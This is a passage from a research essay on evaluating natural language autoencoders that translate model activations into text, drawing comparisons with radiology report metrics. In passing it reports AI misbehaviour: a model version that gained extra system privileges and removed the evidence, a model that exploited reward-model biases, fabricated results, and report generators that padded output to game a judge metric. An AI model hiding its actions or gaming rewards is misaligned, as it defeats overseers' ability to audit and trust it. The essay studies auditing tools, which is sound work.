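Some open claims imply predictions that researchers can check. The judge in Bazzani and Mossing's training reward compares claims about what comes next with four sampled continuations of the text. For a claim that a hint caused an answer, researchers can remove the hint and run the model again. Claims that imply no checkable prediction need a separate verdict, such as "not assessable", and researchers should report how many claims received it alongside any published score. Otherwise, replacing claims about the text with claims about the model's thoughts could improve an explanation's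 score. Bazzani and Mossing's reward has this gap too, since claims about the model's inner state neither raise nor lower it.

### Counting omissions without a reference

To count omissions from an explanation, researchers would need a list of what the activation holds. The source text is an imperfect substitute because a single activation may not store everything in it. For example, many of the patient summaries contain an extra clinical finding, which AVPO recovered 12% of the time and the other trained verbalizers at most 4%. When a verbalizer misses this finding, it omits something from the text, but the finding may not have been in the activation.

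Dingeto distinguishes a storage gap, where the content is not in the activation, from a readout gap, where it is there but the verbalizer doesn't convey it. In one experiment, a program generated stories about a marketplace by filling slots in a template, so the correct content was known exactly. Linear probes could read certain slots from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, while the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. Most of that shortfall is a readout gap, which is a real omission. But on web text with a released NLA, even the probes recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the gist, so many of the missing details had probably never reached the activation.

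Probes can thus give a partial list of what an activation contains. If they reliably detect 20 items and the explanation mentions 12 of them, its recall on those items is 0.60. This figure doesn't cover content for which nobody trained a probe, and a linear probe may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. Probes are still a reasonable standard, because the oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks could usually match linear probes but never clearly beat them.

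Lists of active features cover more content because they need no labels, but they can miss what matters most. In the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited reward models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found features for individual biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias, which the NLA's explanations did mention. Scoring against those features would have given the explanations no credit for their most important statement and no penalty for omitting it.

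Feature lists can be too long as well. A dictionary may contain a feature for the word "How", and an explanation that doesn't mention it has omitted nothing of interest. Scorers would need to weight features by importance before using them to count omissions.

An omission is also less informative in an explanation than in a radiology report. Radiologists routinely state important absences. An NLA explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and doesn't follow this convention, so one that doesn't mention deception is weak evidence that there is none. An auditor could ask an activation oracle about deception directly, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question gives the oracle a cue from which it can guess a plausible answer.

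### Severity

Suppose an explanation makes ten claims and one is false. Its accuracy is 90% whether the false claim names the wrong king or says the model intends to deceive. Naming the wrong king would rarely affect a safety audit, but a false claim of deceptive intent could delay the model's release or lead investigators to look for a problem that doesn't exist.

Auditors rely on statements of this kind. Bazzani and Mossing describe an investigation of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had found a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. NLA explanations described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. If the model had only been tidying up, that one false claim about its motive would have mattered more than any number of invented quotations.

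Corbière and colleagues adapted RadMatch's urgency tiers from American College of Radiology guidelines. Audits could use similar tiers. No study has tested the ones proposed below.

| Tier | What an auditor would do on believing the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| critical | stop a release or a training run | the model is hiding evidence of an exploit |
| urgent | discount a test result or open an investigation | the model believes it is being tested |
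| notable | run another check | the model worked out its answer before calling the tool |
| routine | nothing | the passage mentions a certain king |

As in radiology, the tier should depend on the question being asked. A name is usually routine, but it is critical in an audit of whether a model has memorized details about private people. An omission should get the same tier as a false claim about the same matter, because missing a real deception is at least as serious as inventing one.

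RadMatch counts any hedge on a critical reference finding as a major error, since "possible pneumothorax" could delay treatment when the radiologist was sure. This rule should probably not carry over to explanations of activations, because nobody has established the facts beforehand, and "the model may be hiding something" could be the most accurate description available.

Severity and informativeness can go into one score. For the claims that researchers are able to check, they could calculate

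score = Σ over true claims I(c) − Σ over false claims w(c)

where w(c) is a penalty set by the tier. A claim with probability q of being true raises the expected score only if q · I > (1 − q) · w, which means q > w/(I + w). Take two claims that are each true of one activation in 1,000, so I ≈ 6.9. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong king, naming the king is worthwhile above a probability of 0.13. With a penalty of 50 for a false accusation of deception, the threshold is 0.88. A vague explanation scores about zero, so it beats a bad guess but not a well-supported specific claim. The penalties are invented, and auditors would have to agree on real ones.

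Critical claims also need their own error rate, because most activations give no cause for alarm. In Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test, about 1% of explanations from honest transcripts looked like signs of fabrication. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 explanations, ten of them from transcripts with fabricated results, and five of those ten reveal the fabrication. At that 1% rate, the auditor will see five true alarms and about ten false ones, so only about a third of the alarms will be right. This problem would be hard to see in an accuracy rate averaged over all claims, since claims about genre, topic and wording greatly outnumber critical ones.

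## Does a good reconstruction score mean that the explanation is true?

An NLA's reconstruction score measures how close the reconstructor's vector is to the original activation, so it needs neither a reference text nor a judge. It covers the whole explanation, including claims about the model's beliefs that nobody can check against the input. But experiments from 2026 indicate that a text can score well because it distinguishes one activation from others, even if most of its claims are false.

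### Training and the fraction of variance explained

NLA training has two stages. The first, the warm start, uses summaries that Claude wrote of many texts. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. In the second stage, reinforcement learning without the summaries makes the verbalizer more likely to write text that leads to a small reconstruction error. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same explanations, so the two adapt to each other. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had at the end of the warm start.

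Nothing in this procedure checks whether an explanation is true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the warm start after some early runs without it degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / variance)

The reconstruction error is the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. The variance is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean of all activations. A reconstructor that always output the mean, whatever the explanation, would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1.

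Suppose every reconstruction points 22° away from its activation, about the error Denamganaï measured for a released NLA. Both vectors have length 1, so the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 cos 22° ≈ 0.146. If the variance is 0.50 (an invented figure), FVE is 1 − 0.146/0.50 ≈ 0.71.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically get an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and their Claude NLAs finish at 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

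### Evidence for the score

The scores of all three Claude NLAs on the five tests with known answers rose with FVE during training. This is the best evidence that FVE measures something useful, but the pattern holds within each training run and not between models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three and the best results on four of the five tests. The target models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is hard to interpret.

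A high FVE would be worthless to a human reader if the model that writes the explanations and the reconstructor had developed a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points of each explanation, paraphrased it or translated it into French, and gave the result to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Compressing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but compression also removes information.

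Denamganaï found a similar result when a model from outside the pair reworded explanations of 60 conversations. The median rewording moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. However, 5% of the rewordings moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, even though a judge considered their meaning unchanged.

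Training also removes text that has nothing to do with the activation. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every warm-start summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to end every explanation with this sentence, but reinforcement learning eliminated it in fewer than 100 of its 780 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it uses up some of the explanation's 150-token limit. But a false statement that changes with the activation could still help the reconstructor.

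### High scores for false explanations

To test that possibility, Zhang and Turner asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but entirely false. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on these summaries and another on ordinary ones. A judge then scored the claims in the explanations.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
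| Claims that fit the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims that fit the text at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although over 99% of its claims were false. One possible reason, according to Zhang and Turner, is that the final word of the text provides most of the information needed for reconstruction. Claude usually quoted that word correctly even when it invented everything else. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of the summaries, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

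The other possibility is that the false claims follow a pattern. If the verbalizer described every baking recipe as a text about dogs, the reconstructor could learn that "dogs" means baking. The paraphrase tests wouldn't detect such a code, because rewording a false claim doesn't change its meaning. The experiment shows that explanations can have a high FVE even when almost all their claims are false, but it used one small model, so it can't show how often this happens in larger ones.

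FVE describes an NLA's average performance, but researchers can also use the reconstructor to examine single claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims about the input from explanations, one at a time, and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, it rose more when they deleted a true claim than when they deleted a false one. It also rose more when a deleted false claim was related to the text than when it was unrelated. Both patterns were noisy within individual transcripts, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim. An auditor could use deletion to decide which claims to examine first, but would need other evidence to decide whether those claims are true.

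### Choosing between a true and a false account

In October 2026, Denamganaï published a more direct test. It used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and one activation from each of 40 conversations. For each activation, the reconstructor turned several candidate explanations into vectors, and the candidate whose vector was closest to the activation was selected. The explanation the verbalizer had written counted as the true one.

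In one version, the true account was compared with explanations of activations from eight other conversations. In another, it was compared with copies in which a language model had changed one, two or four claims but kept the length, grammar and structure. Denamganaï used only the edits that a judge confirmed had changed the meaning. As a control, a program replaced single words without deliberately making any claim false.

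| Competitors | Share of comparisons the original explanation won |
|---|---|
| explanations of other activations | 1.00 (320 of 320) |
| the same explanation with 1, 2 or 4 claims changed | 0.56–0.64 |
| the same explanation with one word replaced | 0.48–0.51 |

Guessing would give a win rate of 0.5. With one changed claim, the win rate was 0.602, and its 95% interval (0.471 to 0.728, from 35 conversations) includes chance. So the reconstructor always identified which activation an explanation belonged to, but it had little or no ability to detect a changed claim.

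In one example, an edit to the explanation changed the user's field from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. Across conversations, edits of this size increased the angle between the reconstruction and the activation by an average of 0.06°. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78°. The score therefore penalized harmless rewording about thirty times as much as a changed claim.

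A small edit has so little effect on the error because the reconstruction is already far from the target and the edit moves it mostly sideways. Replacing one token turned the reconstruction by about 1.6°, almost at right angles to its existing error of 22°. If the two are exactly at right angles, the new error is arccos(cos 22° × cos 1.6°) ≈ 22.06°.

The "true" and "false" labels in this test may be wrong, because Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's own explanation was true. Lek and colleagues judged 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for this model to be contradicted or unsupported. If that rate applied to the claims that were edited, most comparisons would have been between two false claims. Even a perfect detector of truth would then have picked the claim labeled "true" in only about 0.074 × 1 + 0.926 × 0.5 ≈ 54% of comparisons. The claims that were edited may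 have been more accurate than average, but nobody checked. Some of the details may also be missing from the activation, in which case no method of reading the activation could have chosen correctly.

The geometric result doesn't depend on these labels. Changing one word barely moves the score, whether the original word was right or wrong, so the score can't reveal one false claim in a long explanation.

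Training can put more specific information into the explanations even though the reconstruction score hardly changes when a single detail is wrong. Lek and colleagues compared explanations of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked a judge "Who lent the book?" and measured how much more probability it gave the right answer when it read the matching explanation instead of the other one. After the warm start, the matching explanation typically made the right answer about 2 to 3 times as probable as the other explanation did. A few hundred training steps later, the factor was about 3 to 11.

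### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the reconstruction criterion itself. They imagine a two-part explanation. The first part is that the activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, while the second describes what the activation does, which is mostly what an auditor wants to know.

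The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the words alone. If so, deleting the statement about bad news wouldn't lower the score. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector. An experiment on the target model could distinguish these explanations, because they predict different behaviour when someone changes the activation.

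Šekrst and Geld read the deletion results the same way. A false claim about a related subject helps reconstruction more than an equally false one about an unrelated subject. This suggests that the score responds to closeness of topic, and that true claims help more because they are usually the closest.

One objection is that characterizing words do affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, the reconstructed vector changed enough to alter the model's choice of numbers. Šekrst and Geld reply that this evidence came from the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. That seems right, but it also means that researchers can use an NLA to test some of its own claims. Šekrst and Geld propose editing the characterizing part of an explanation and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives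 that part no support. If it does, researchers can add the difference to the activation and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

Their argument shows that a good score can't establish that a statement about what an activation does is true, but it doesn't show that such statements are usually false. The example in which the second part contributes nothing is deliberately simplified, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input. Nobody has measured how much reconstruction depends on claims about the model's purposes.

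### Metrics as rewards in radiology

FVE measures the same error that training reduces, so we would expect it to improve. Radiology researchers faced this problem when they trained report generators on the metrics they also used for evaluation.

The early results were encouraging. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, first trained a generator to imitate radiologists' reports and then continued with reinforcement learning. The reward was based on RadGraph's entity graphs of the generated and reference reports. In the most successful version, it was the F1 score of matching entities, where two entities matched if they had the same text and label and if both or neither took part in a relation.

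On MIMIC-CXR, the score used as the reward rose from 20.2 to 34.7 out of 100. F1 on five CheXbert labels, which were not part of the reward, rose from 44.8 to 62.2, and from 33.1 to 49.1 on reports from a different collection. On metrics of factual correctness, the system beat the best earlier results by up to 14.2% on MIMIC-CXR and 25.3% on the other collection. A stricter reward, which also required the type and target of each relation to match, raised the CheXbert score only to 51.4. All these metrics compare a report with the same kind of reference, so they could miss the same errors, but gains on a metric outside the reward are much better evidence than gains on the reward itself.

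A more sophisticated metric was easier to exploit. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had the generator CheXagent write four reports for each X-ray, used the language-model judge GREEN to choose the best and the worst, and trained CheXagent to prefer the best. GREEN's score is the number of matched findings divided by the number of matched findings plus significant errors. Among the versions trained with the most common method, the one with the highest GREEN score wrote reports that averaged 140.2 words, up from 55.8 before this training, and most of the added text was repetition. The radiologists' reports averaged 58.4 words.

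GREEN's formula suggests why repeating correct findings could raise a report's score. A report with three matched findings and three significant errors scores 3/6 = 0.50. If it states each correct finding twice and the judge counts the repeats, it scores 6/9 ≈ 0.67 with the same three errors. The preferred and rejected reports differed in average length by only 6.9%, so training greatly amplified a small length bias.

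Hein and colleagues dealt with this by dividing GREEN by the ratio of the report's length to the reference's whenever the report was longer. They didn't repeat the training with the new score, but when they used it to choose among training settings, the average length under the same method fell to 68.7 words. Reports from the improved generator CheXagent-2 grew much less, from 46.8 words to 60.9, close to the radiologists' average.

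BERTScore is less sensitive to clinical errors than GREEN, but it was a better reward for CheXagent. The average of four CheXbert scores rose from 47.9 to 54.6 at best with BERTScore as the judge, but only to 51.7 with GREEN. Hein and colleagues suggest that training had exploited GREEN more. GREEN was the better reward for CheXagent-2, so neither metric is always better to train on. But the CheXagent result shows that the metric that agrees best with radiologists on existing reports isn't necessarily the best reward.

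Corbière and colleagues cite the CheXagent result as a reason to count errors, since repeating a correct finding doesn't reduce an error count. An NLA can't gain by writing ever longer explanations, because their length is limited, but it can fill the available space with whatever helps reconstruction most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some explanations quoted sentences from the input word for word, although the quotes weren't their main content. Such quotes can raise FVE, but they only repeat text that the auditor already has.

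The comparison with radiology is an inference. An important difference is that RadGraph and GREEN compare a generated report with one that a radiologist has already written, while the reconstructor has no such reference and learns from the verbalizer's text while scoring it.

### Whether training increases false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing steadily declined. If deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, training should have gradually removed the false ones.

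Lek and colleagues found that matters got worse. They repeated the standard training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and followed an index of two problems:

index = ½ (R/R₀ + D/D₀)

R is the share of claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support, and D is the number of writing defects per explanation. R₀ and D₀ are their values after the warm start. The index rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

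The index in these correlations doesn't by itself show that unsupported claims increased, because it would rise to 1.5 if R stayed the same and D doubled. FVE also rises throughout training, so it would correlate with anything else that grows over the same period. But when Lek and colleagues measured unsupported content separately, they found that it had risen by up to 11 percentage points late in training. Zhang and Turner's results with ordinary summaries are consistent with this.

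Both sides may be right about their own NLAs. The evidence of growth comes from open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the flat rate comes from Claude models. The judges and definitions also differed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted verifiably false claims, while Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text did not support. Scoring the same NLAs with both judges would show how much of the disagreement is due to measurement.

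Both results fit the idea that a false claim can help the reconstructor. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle still moves the vector towards Korean history. Training doesn't push the verbalizer to leave the chronicle out unless it has a true detail that does this better.

### Flow-NLA

According to Lek and colleagues, part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to produce a single vector. When several activations fit an explanation, the reconstructor's best guess points in the direction of their average, so the reward can't reflect anything else about them.

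They illustrate this with activations that point up, down, left or right with equal probability. Suppose the activation points right and the explanation is "horizontal". This is informative because it rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, or 2 on average. Without the explanation, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 across the four directions, which also average 2, so the verbalizer gets no credit for "horizontal".

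Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a different task. It receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation,

noisy copy = a × activation + b × random noise, with a² + b² = 1

and has to remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. Without the explanation, the reconstructor can't tell which of the two is correct. With "horizontal", it can rule out up. The verbalizer's reward adds up how well the reconstructor does at many noise levels, so it now earns credit for this explanation. For the standard NLA and Flow-NLA, the results were:

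| Target model | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 |

Usefulness for answering questions about the source text hardly changed. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification were slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus and slightly better for Gemma.

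Flow-NLA is an improvement, but most of the claims in its explanations are still unsupported. The new reward doesn't check whether claims are true either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still favour unsupported wording. Their theory explains why the standard reward misses some information, but it doesn't clearly explain why capturing that information should lead to fewer false claims. They also note that they ran the two methods differently, which makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to the new reward.

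### How long to train

In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, scores on auditing tests rose steeply at first and then diverged, with two falling while the reconstruction reward was still improving. This pattern appears in the average of twelve runs, three for each of four versions of the training method, so one bad run probably doesn't explain it.

More training may not help if the activation doesn't contain the information being tested. This could explain why results on hint influence stayed level, since that test depends on what the model would have done without the hint. In other cases, the verbalizer may still be learning to report the information, as with secret words, where scores kept rising for most of training.

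The declines probably have another cause. The activation may encode a book's era or a mathematical technique, but mentioning it may improve reconstruction less than something else the verbalizer could write in the same space. Longer training then raises FVE by replacing the statement that is more useful to the auditor with one that improves reconstruction more.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a similar effect when they took verbalizers from different stages of NLA training and then trained them to answer questions about activations. The version with only the warm start sometimes did better than versions with more NLA training and a higher FVE. Developers who always keep the version with the highest FVE may therefore discard a better one. They could save several versions during training and choose among them using tests with known answers, including the kind of question an auditor will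 ask.

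## Would the same text appear without the image or the activation?

Even when a test has known answers, a system may be able to pass it without using its input. A report generator, for example, might do so by writing "no pneumothorax" for every patient. Researchers can check for this with a blind baseline, which is a text or answer produced without access to the image or activation. If the baseline scores as well as the system, the score is no evidence that the system used its input, although its statements may still be true.

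### One normal report for every patient

Corbière and colleagues used RadMatch to compare report generators with a fixed "normal template". For MIMIC-CXR, they took the findings section that recurs most often, word for word, in the normal reports of the training data. They submitted this description of a healthy chest, almost unchanged, for all 2,347 test studies.

The template misses most abnormalities but makes almost no false claims. A generator can beat the template only if it correctly reports more significant findings than it invents. The table gives the average number of significant errors per report.

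| Report | Missed or contradicted findings | Unsupported claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent-2 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| MAIRA-2 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 2.28 |
| Normal template | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| Empty report | 2.86 | 0 | 2.86 |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.09 | 1.22 | 3.31 |

Reports from CheXagent-2, the best of the ten models, have only 18% fewer errors than a template report that doesn't use the image. Two other models also did statistically significantly better than the template. MedGemma-27B did worse than an empty report, although RadRef uses that model to read images. On IU-Xray, a collection of mostly normal chest X-rays, the template has 0.38 errors per report, and no model did statistically significantly better.

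The results for CT were much worse. Corbière and colleagues tested 13 models on four collections in 41 runs, and 38 were statistically worse than the template. On one collection of abdominal scans, nnFoundationViT missed 1.99 significant findings per report, against the template's 2.41, but also made 1.70 unsupported claims. Most runs used scans from a collection that the model had not trained on, which partly explains the poor results. But of the 14 runs on collections that the model had trained on, 11 were still worse than the template.

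This comparison counts a false claim as heavily as a missed finding. If a false claim counted only a quarter as much, 13 of the 41 runs would beat the template. A radiologist who checks every draft might prefer that weighting, since deleting a false finding may be easier than noticing a missing one. Some "unsupported" claims may also be real findings that the reference report left out. On the abdominal collection, however, the best run would match the template only if 69% of its unsupported claims were no longer counted as errors.

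The template is also a useful test of other metrics. On CT-RATE, a chest CT collection, RadMatch ranks the template third, behind two models that make fewer significant errors. ROUGE-L, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and GREEN rank it first, which suggests that they give high scores to its stock phrases. CheXbert F1 ranks it last, presumably because it reports no abnormalities.

### Findings that follow expectation

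A blind baseline shows how much a generator gains from the image overall. Researchers can test whether a particular statement depends on the image by comparing how often the generator makes it when it is true and when it is false.

The CT model Merlin fails this check badly. It reported a hysterectomy, the surgical removal of the uterus, in 84% of the studies in one collection, and in 86% of the studies whose reference report describes a prostate.

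Less absurd claims can be almost as uninformative. On CT-RATE, the model CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of the studies whose reference mentions it and in 49% of the others. For NV-Reason-CT the figures were 47% and 11%. Bayes' rule shows what these rates mean for a reader:

odds after the report = odds before × (rate when present / rate when absent)

Suppose a third of patients have atelectasis, so the odds are 1 to 2. If CT-CHAT reports it, the odds rise by a factor of 57/49 ≈ 1.16, which raises the probability from 33% to 37%. If NV-Reason-CT reports it, the factor is about 4.3 and the probability rises to 68%. CT-CHAT mentions atelectasis in more of the patients who have it, but its mention is very weak evidence that a particular patient does.

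### Comparisons with scans that the model never saw

Some statements can't come from the image. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones and write that the heart is "unchanged" or an effusion "increased". A generator that receives a single image has nothing to compare it with, so any such statement is a guess.

Some report generators refer to earlier examinations they have no access to. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) traced this to the training data. At least one of 18 keywords that signal a comparison appeared in 76.3% of MIMIC-CXR reports. The true share of reports with comparisons is probably lower, because the keywords also match phrases such as "emphysematous change", which names a condition rather than a change over time. All three generators in the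 paper's example produced such comparisons. One, R2Gen, wrote that the outlines of the heart and the central chest "are stable". In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), a keyword search found references to earlier examinations in 43.0% of the reports by the generator RadTex, which had no access to any.

These invented references to prior exams waste a radiologist's time and can also leave out the current finding. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* that "cardiac size is unchanged" doesn't tell the reader whether the heart is enlarged.

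Scoring against a reference report can hide the problem. The radiologist who wrote the reference had the earlier scan, so a generator that guesses "unchanged" without seeing it will often match the reference and get credit. Banerjee and colleagues expected this and scored their models against both the original reports and copies from which GPT-4 had removed most of the comparisons with earlier scans.

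One remedy is to remove comparisons with earlier scans from the training data. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model to mark words that refer to earlier scans, deleted them throughout MIMIC-CXR and retrained the generator CXR-RePaiR. Its best BERTScore against reports from which medical experts had removed such references rose from 0.229 to 0.235. For RadTex, deleting whole sentences eliminated 99.8% of the invented references but lowered F1 on the CheXpert labels by 4.0%.

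Banerjee and colleagues instead corrected a generator that was already trained. Using 19,806 pairs of reports, they trained it to prefer GPT-4's edited copy of each report to the original. The generator then wrote 3.2 to 4.8 times fewer lines with invented comparisons, depending on how much weight the training gave to the edited lines, and its clinical accuracy scores held up. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the comparisons, so the preferred reports still contained some.

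Developers can also give the generator the earlier scans. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) notes that statements about change are appropriate when the writer has something to compare.

### Swapped X-rays and empty reports

Blind tests can also expose a weak metric. A metric meant to check a report against the image should give different results when someone replaces the image. Schwartz and colleagues tested RadRef this way by scoring every ReXVal report against another patient's X-ray. They repeated the shuffle 20 times and measured RadRef's agreement with the radiologists each time. Agreement with the right X-rays was 4.1 standard deviations above the average of the shuffled trials, so the score does depend on the image.

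They also shuffled the reports, which lets them include metrics that never use the image. RadFact's agreement with the right reports was 6.0 standard deviations above the shuffled average. The figure was 4.8 for GREEN, 3.6 for RadRef, 1.9 for BERTScore and −0.1 for BLEU-4.

The BLEU-4 result is hard to interpret. BLEU-4 agreed with radiologists on ReXVal no better than chance even before shuffling, so shuffling had no real agreement to remove. The numbers also measure how clearly a metric depends on its input rather than how strongly. If the shuffled trials vary little, even a small drop in agreement can amount to many standard deviations.

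The second test compares a real report with an empty one. On 150 studies, Schwartz and colleagues counted how often each metric scored the empty report higher than MAIRA-2's report, counting each tie as half.

| Metric | Empty report wins |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 1.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 6.7% |
| GREEN | 10.7% |
| CheXbert F1 | 21.0% |
| RadRef | 30.7% |
| CRIMSON | 54.7% |
| BERTScore | 90.7% |

A low percentage isn't necessarily a good sign. GREEN's formula gives an empty report 0, the lowest possible score, so the empty report can tie with MAIRA-2's report but never beat it. If the software follows the formula, 10.7% means that MAIRA-2 also scored 0 on about 21% of the studies. The same applies to BLEU-4 and RadGraph F1, so none of the three metrics can score a report below an empty one, even if it describes a collapsed lung that the patient doesn't have.

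CRIMSON can, because false findings push its score below zero. Its 54.7% may also include patients with normal chests. CRIMSON ignores normal findings, so an empty report probably gets full marks on those patients and MAIRA-2 can at best tie. BERTScore's 90.7% is probably a result of how the software handles empty reports, since the formula averages over the candidate's words and an empty report has none.

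On a larger set of 500 studies, 26.0% of MAIRA-2's reports and 19.6% of LLaVA-Rad's had RadRef scores below zero, the score of an empty report. A similar share of the radiologists' own reports scored below zero, even though the radiologists had the highest average score, so a negative score does not reliably indicate that a particular report is bad.

### Answering from the input text

A blind baseline in radiology is given no information about the patient. For activations, a baseline that is given the target model's input text is usually more informative than a blind one, because researchers already have that text. Li and colleagues asked whether verbalizers convey privileged information, which they define as information accessible only by inspecting the model's internal states, not by prompting the model.

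The experiments used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, each as both target and verbalizer. The questions came from a dataset that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work. For example, the target model might process a text about the United States, and the verbalizer would have to name the country's currency. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

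A verbalizer trained on LatentQA's questions received the activations. The baseline was the ordinary model, which received the text and the question but no activations.

Li and colleagues also tested an intermediate method. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstructed text, including any mistakes, to the ordinary model. The table shows Llama's accuracy, with the average in the last column calculated by hand.

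| Question about | Verbalizer with activations | Model with the input text | Model with recovered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| a food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| an athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| an athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| a product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| a star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

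On Ministral, the text-only baseline scored slightly higher than the verbalizer, 0.68 to 0.61. Patchscopes averaged only 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral, even though it had one attempt per layer and got credit if any attempt contained the answer.

Recovering the text from a single activation was harder. The best version averaged about 0.31 in that setting, somewhat below Patchscopes, though Li and colleagues judged the two methods about equal on half of the question types.

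These results show that the verbalizer could work by reconstructing the text, and that this dataset can't be used to determine whether it does. Bauer and colleagues list this confound, which they call text inversion, among the reasons that activation oracles are hard to evaluate.

Zhao and colleagues later based a method on the objection. Their verbalizer, AVPO, is first trained only to reconstruct the source text, without any questions. At that stage, a small version scored 0.411, against 0.516 for LatentQA. After further training, AVPO outperformed the verbalizers that had been trained on questions. Recovering the text well is apparently enough to do well on this kind of benchmark.

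### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and taught the facts about them to only one model. Their dataset, PersonaQA, gives each person a country, a favourite food, drink, sport and board game, and a favourite type of music. The target model learned these from made-up biographies and interviews. There are three versions:

- In the ordinary version, the facts fit the name. A person with a Korean name might come from Korea, for example.
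- In the shuffled version, the facts are real foods, countries and so on, but they no longer fit the name.
- In the fantasy version, the names and the facts are both made up.

The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama, calculated by hand from the published results.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
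| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalizer evidently read the name and guessed the other facts instead of reading them from the activations. It named the right country 72% of the time in the ordinary version, but only 3% of the time when the facts no longer fit the names. When it was given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. It may have beaten the text-only baseline in the ordinary version because it was trained to answer briefly, while the baseline tends to write long answers and the scoring program ignores everything after 20 tokens.

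Patchscopes' score of 0.12 on the shuffled version comes mainly from sports and board games. Li and colleagues attribute this to luck, because these categories have few possible answers and Patchscopes gets many attempts.

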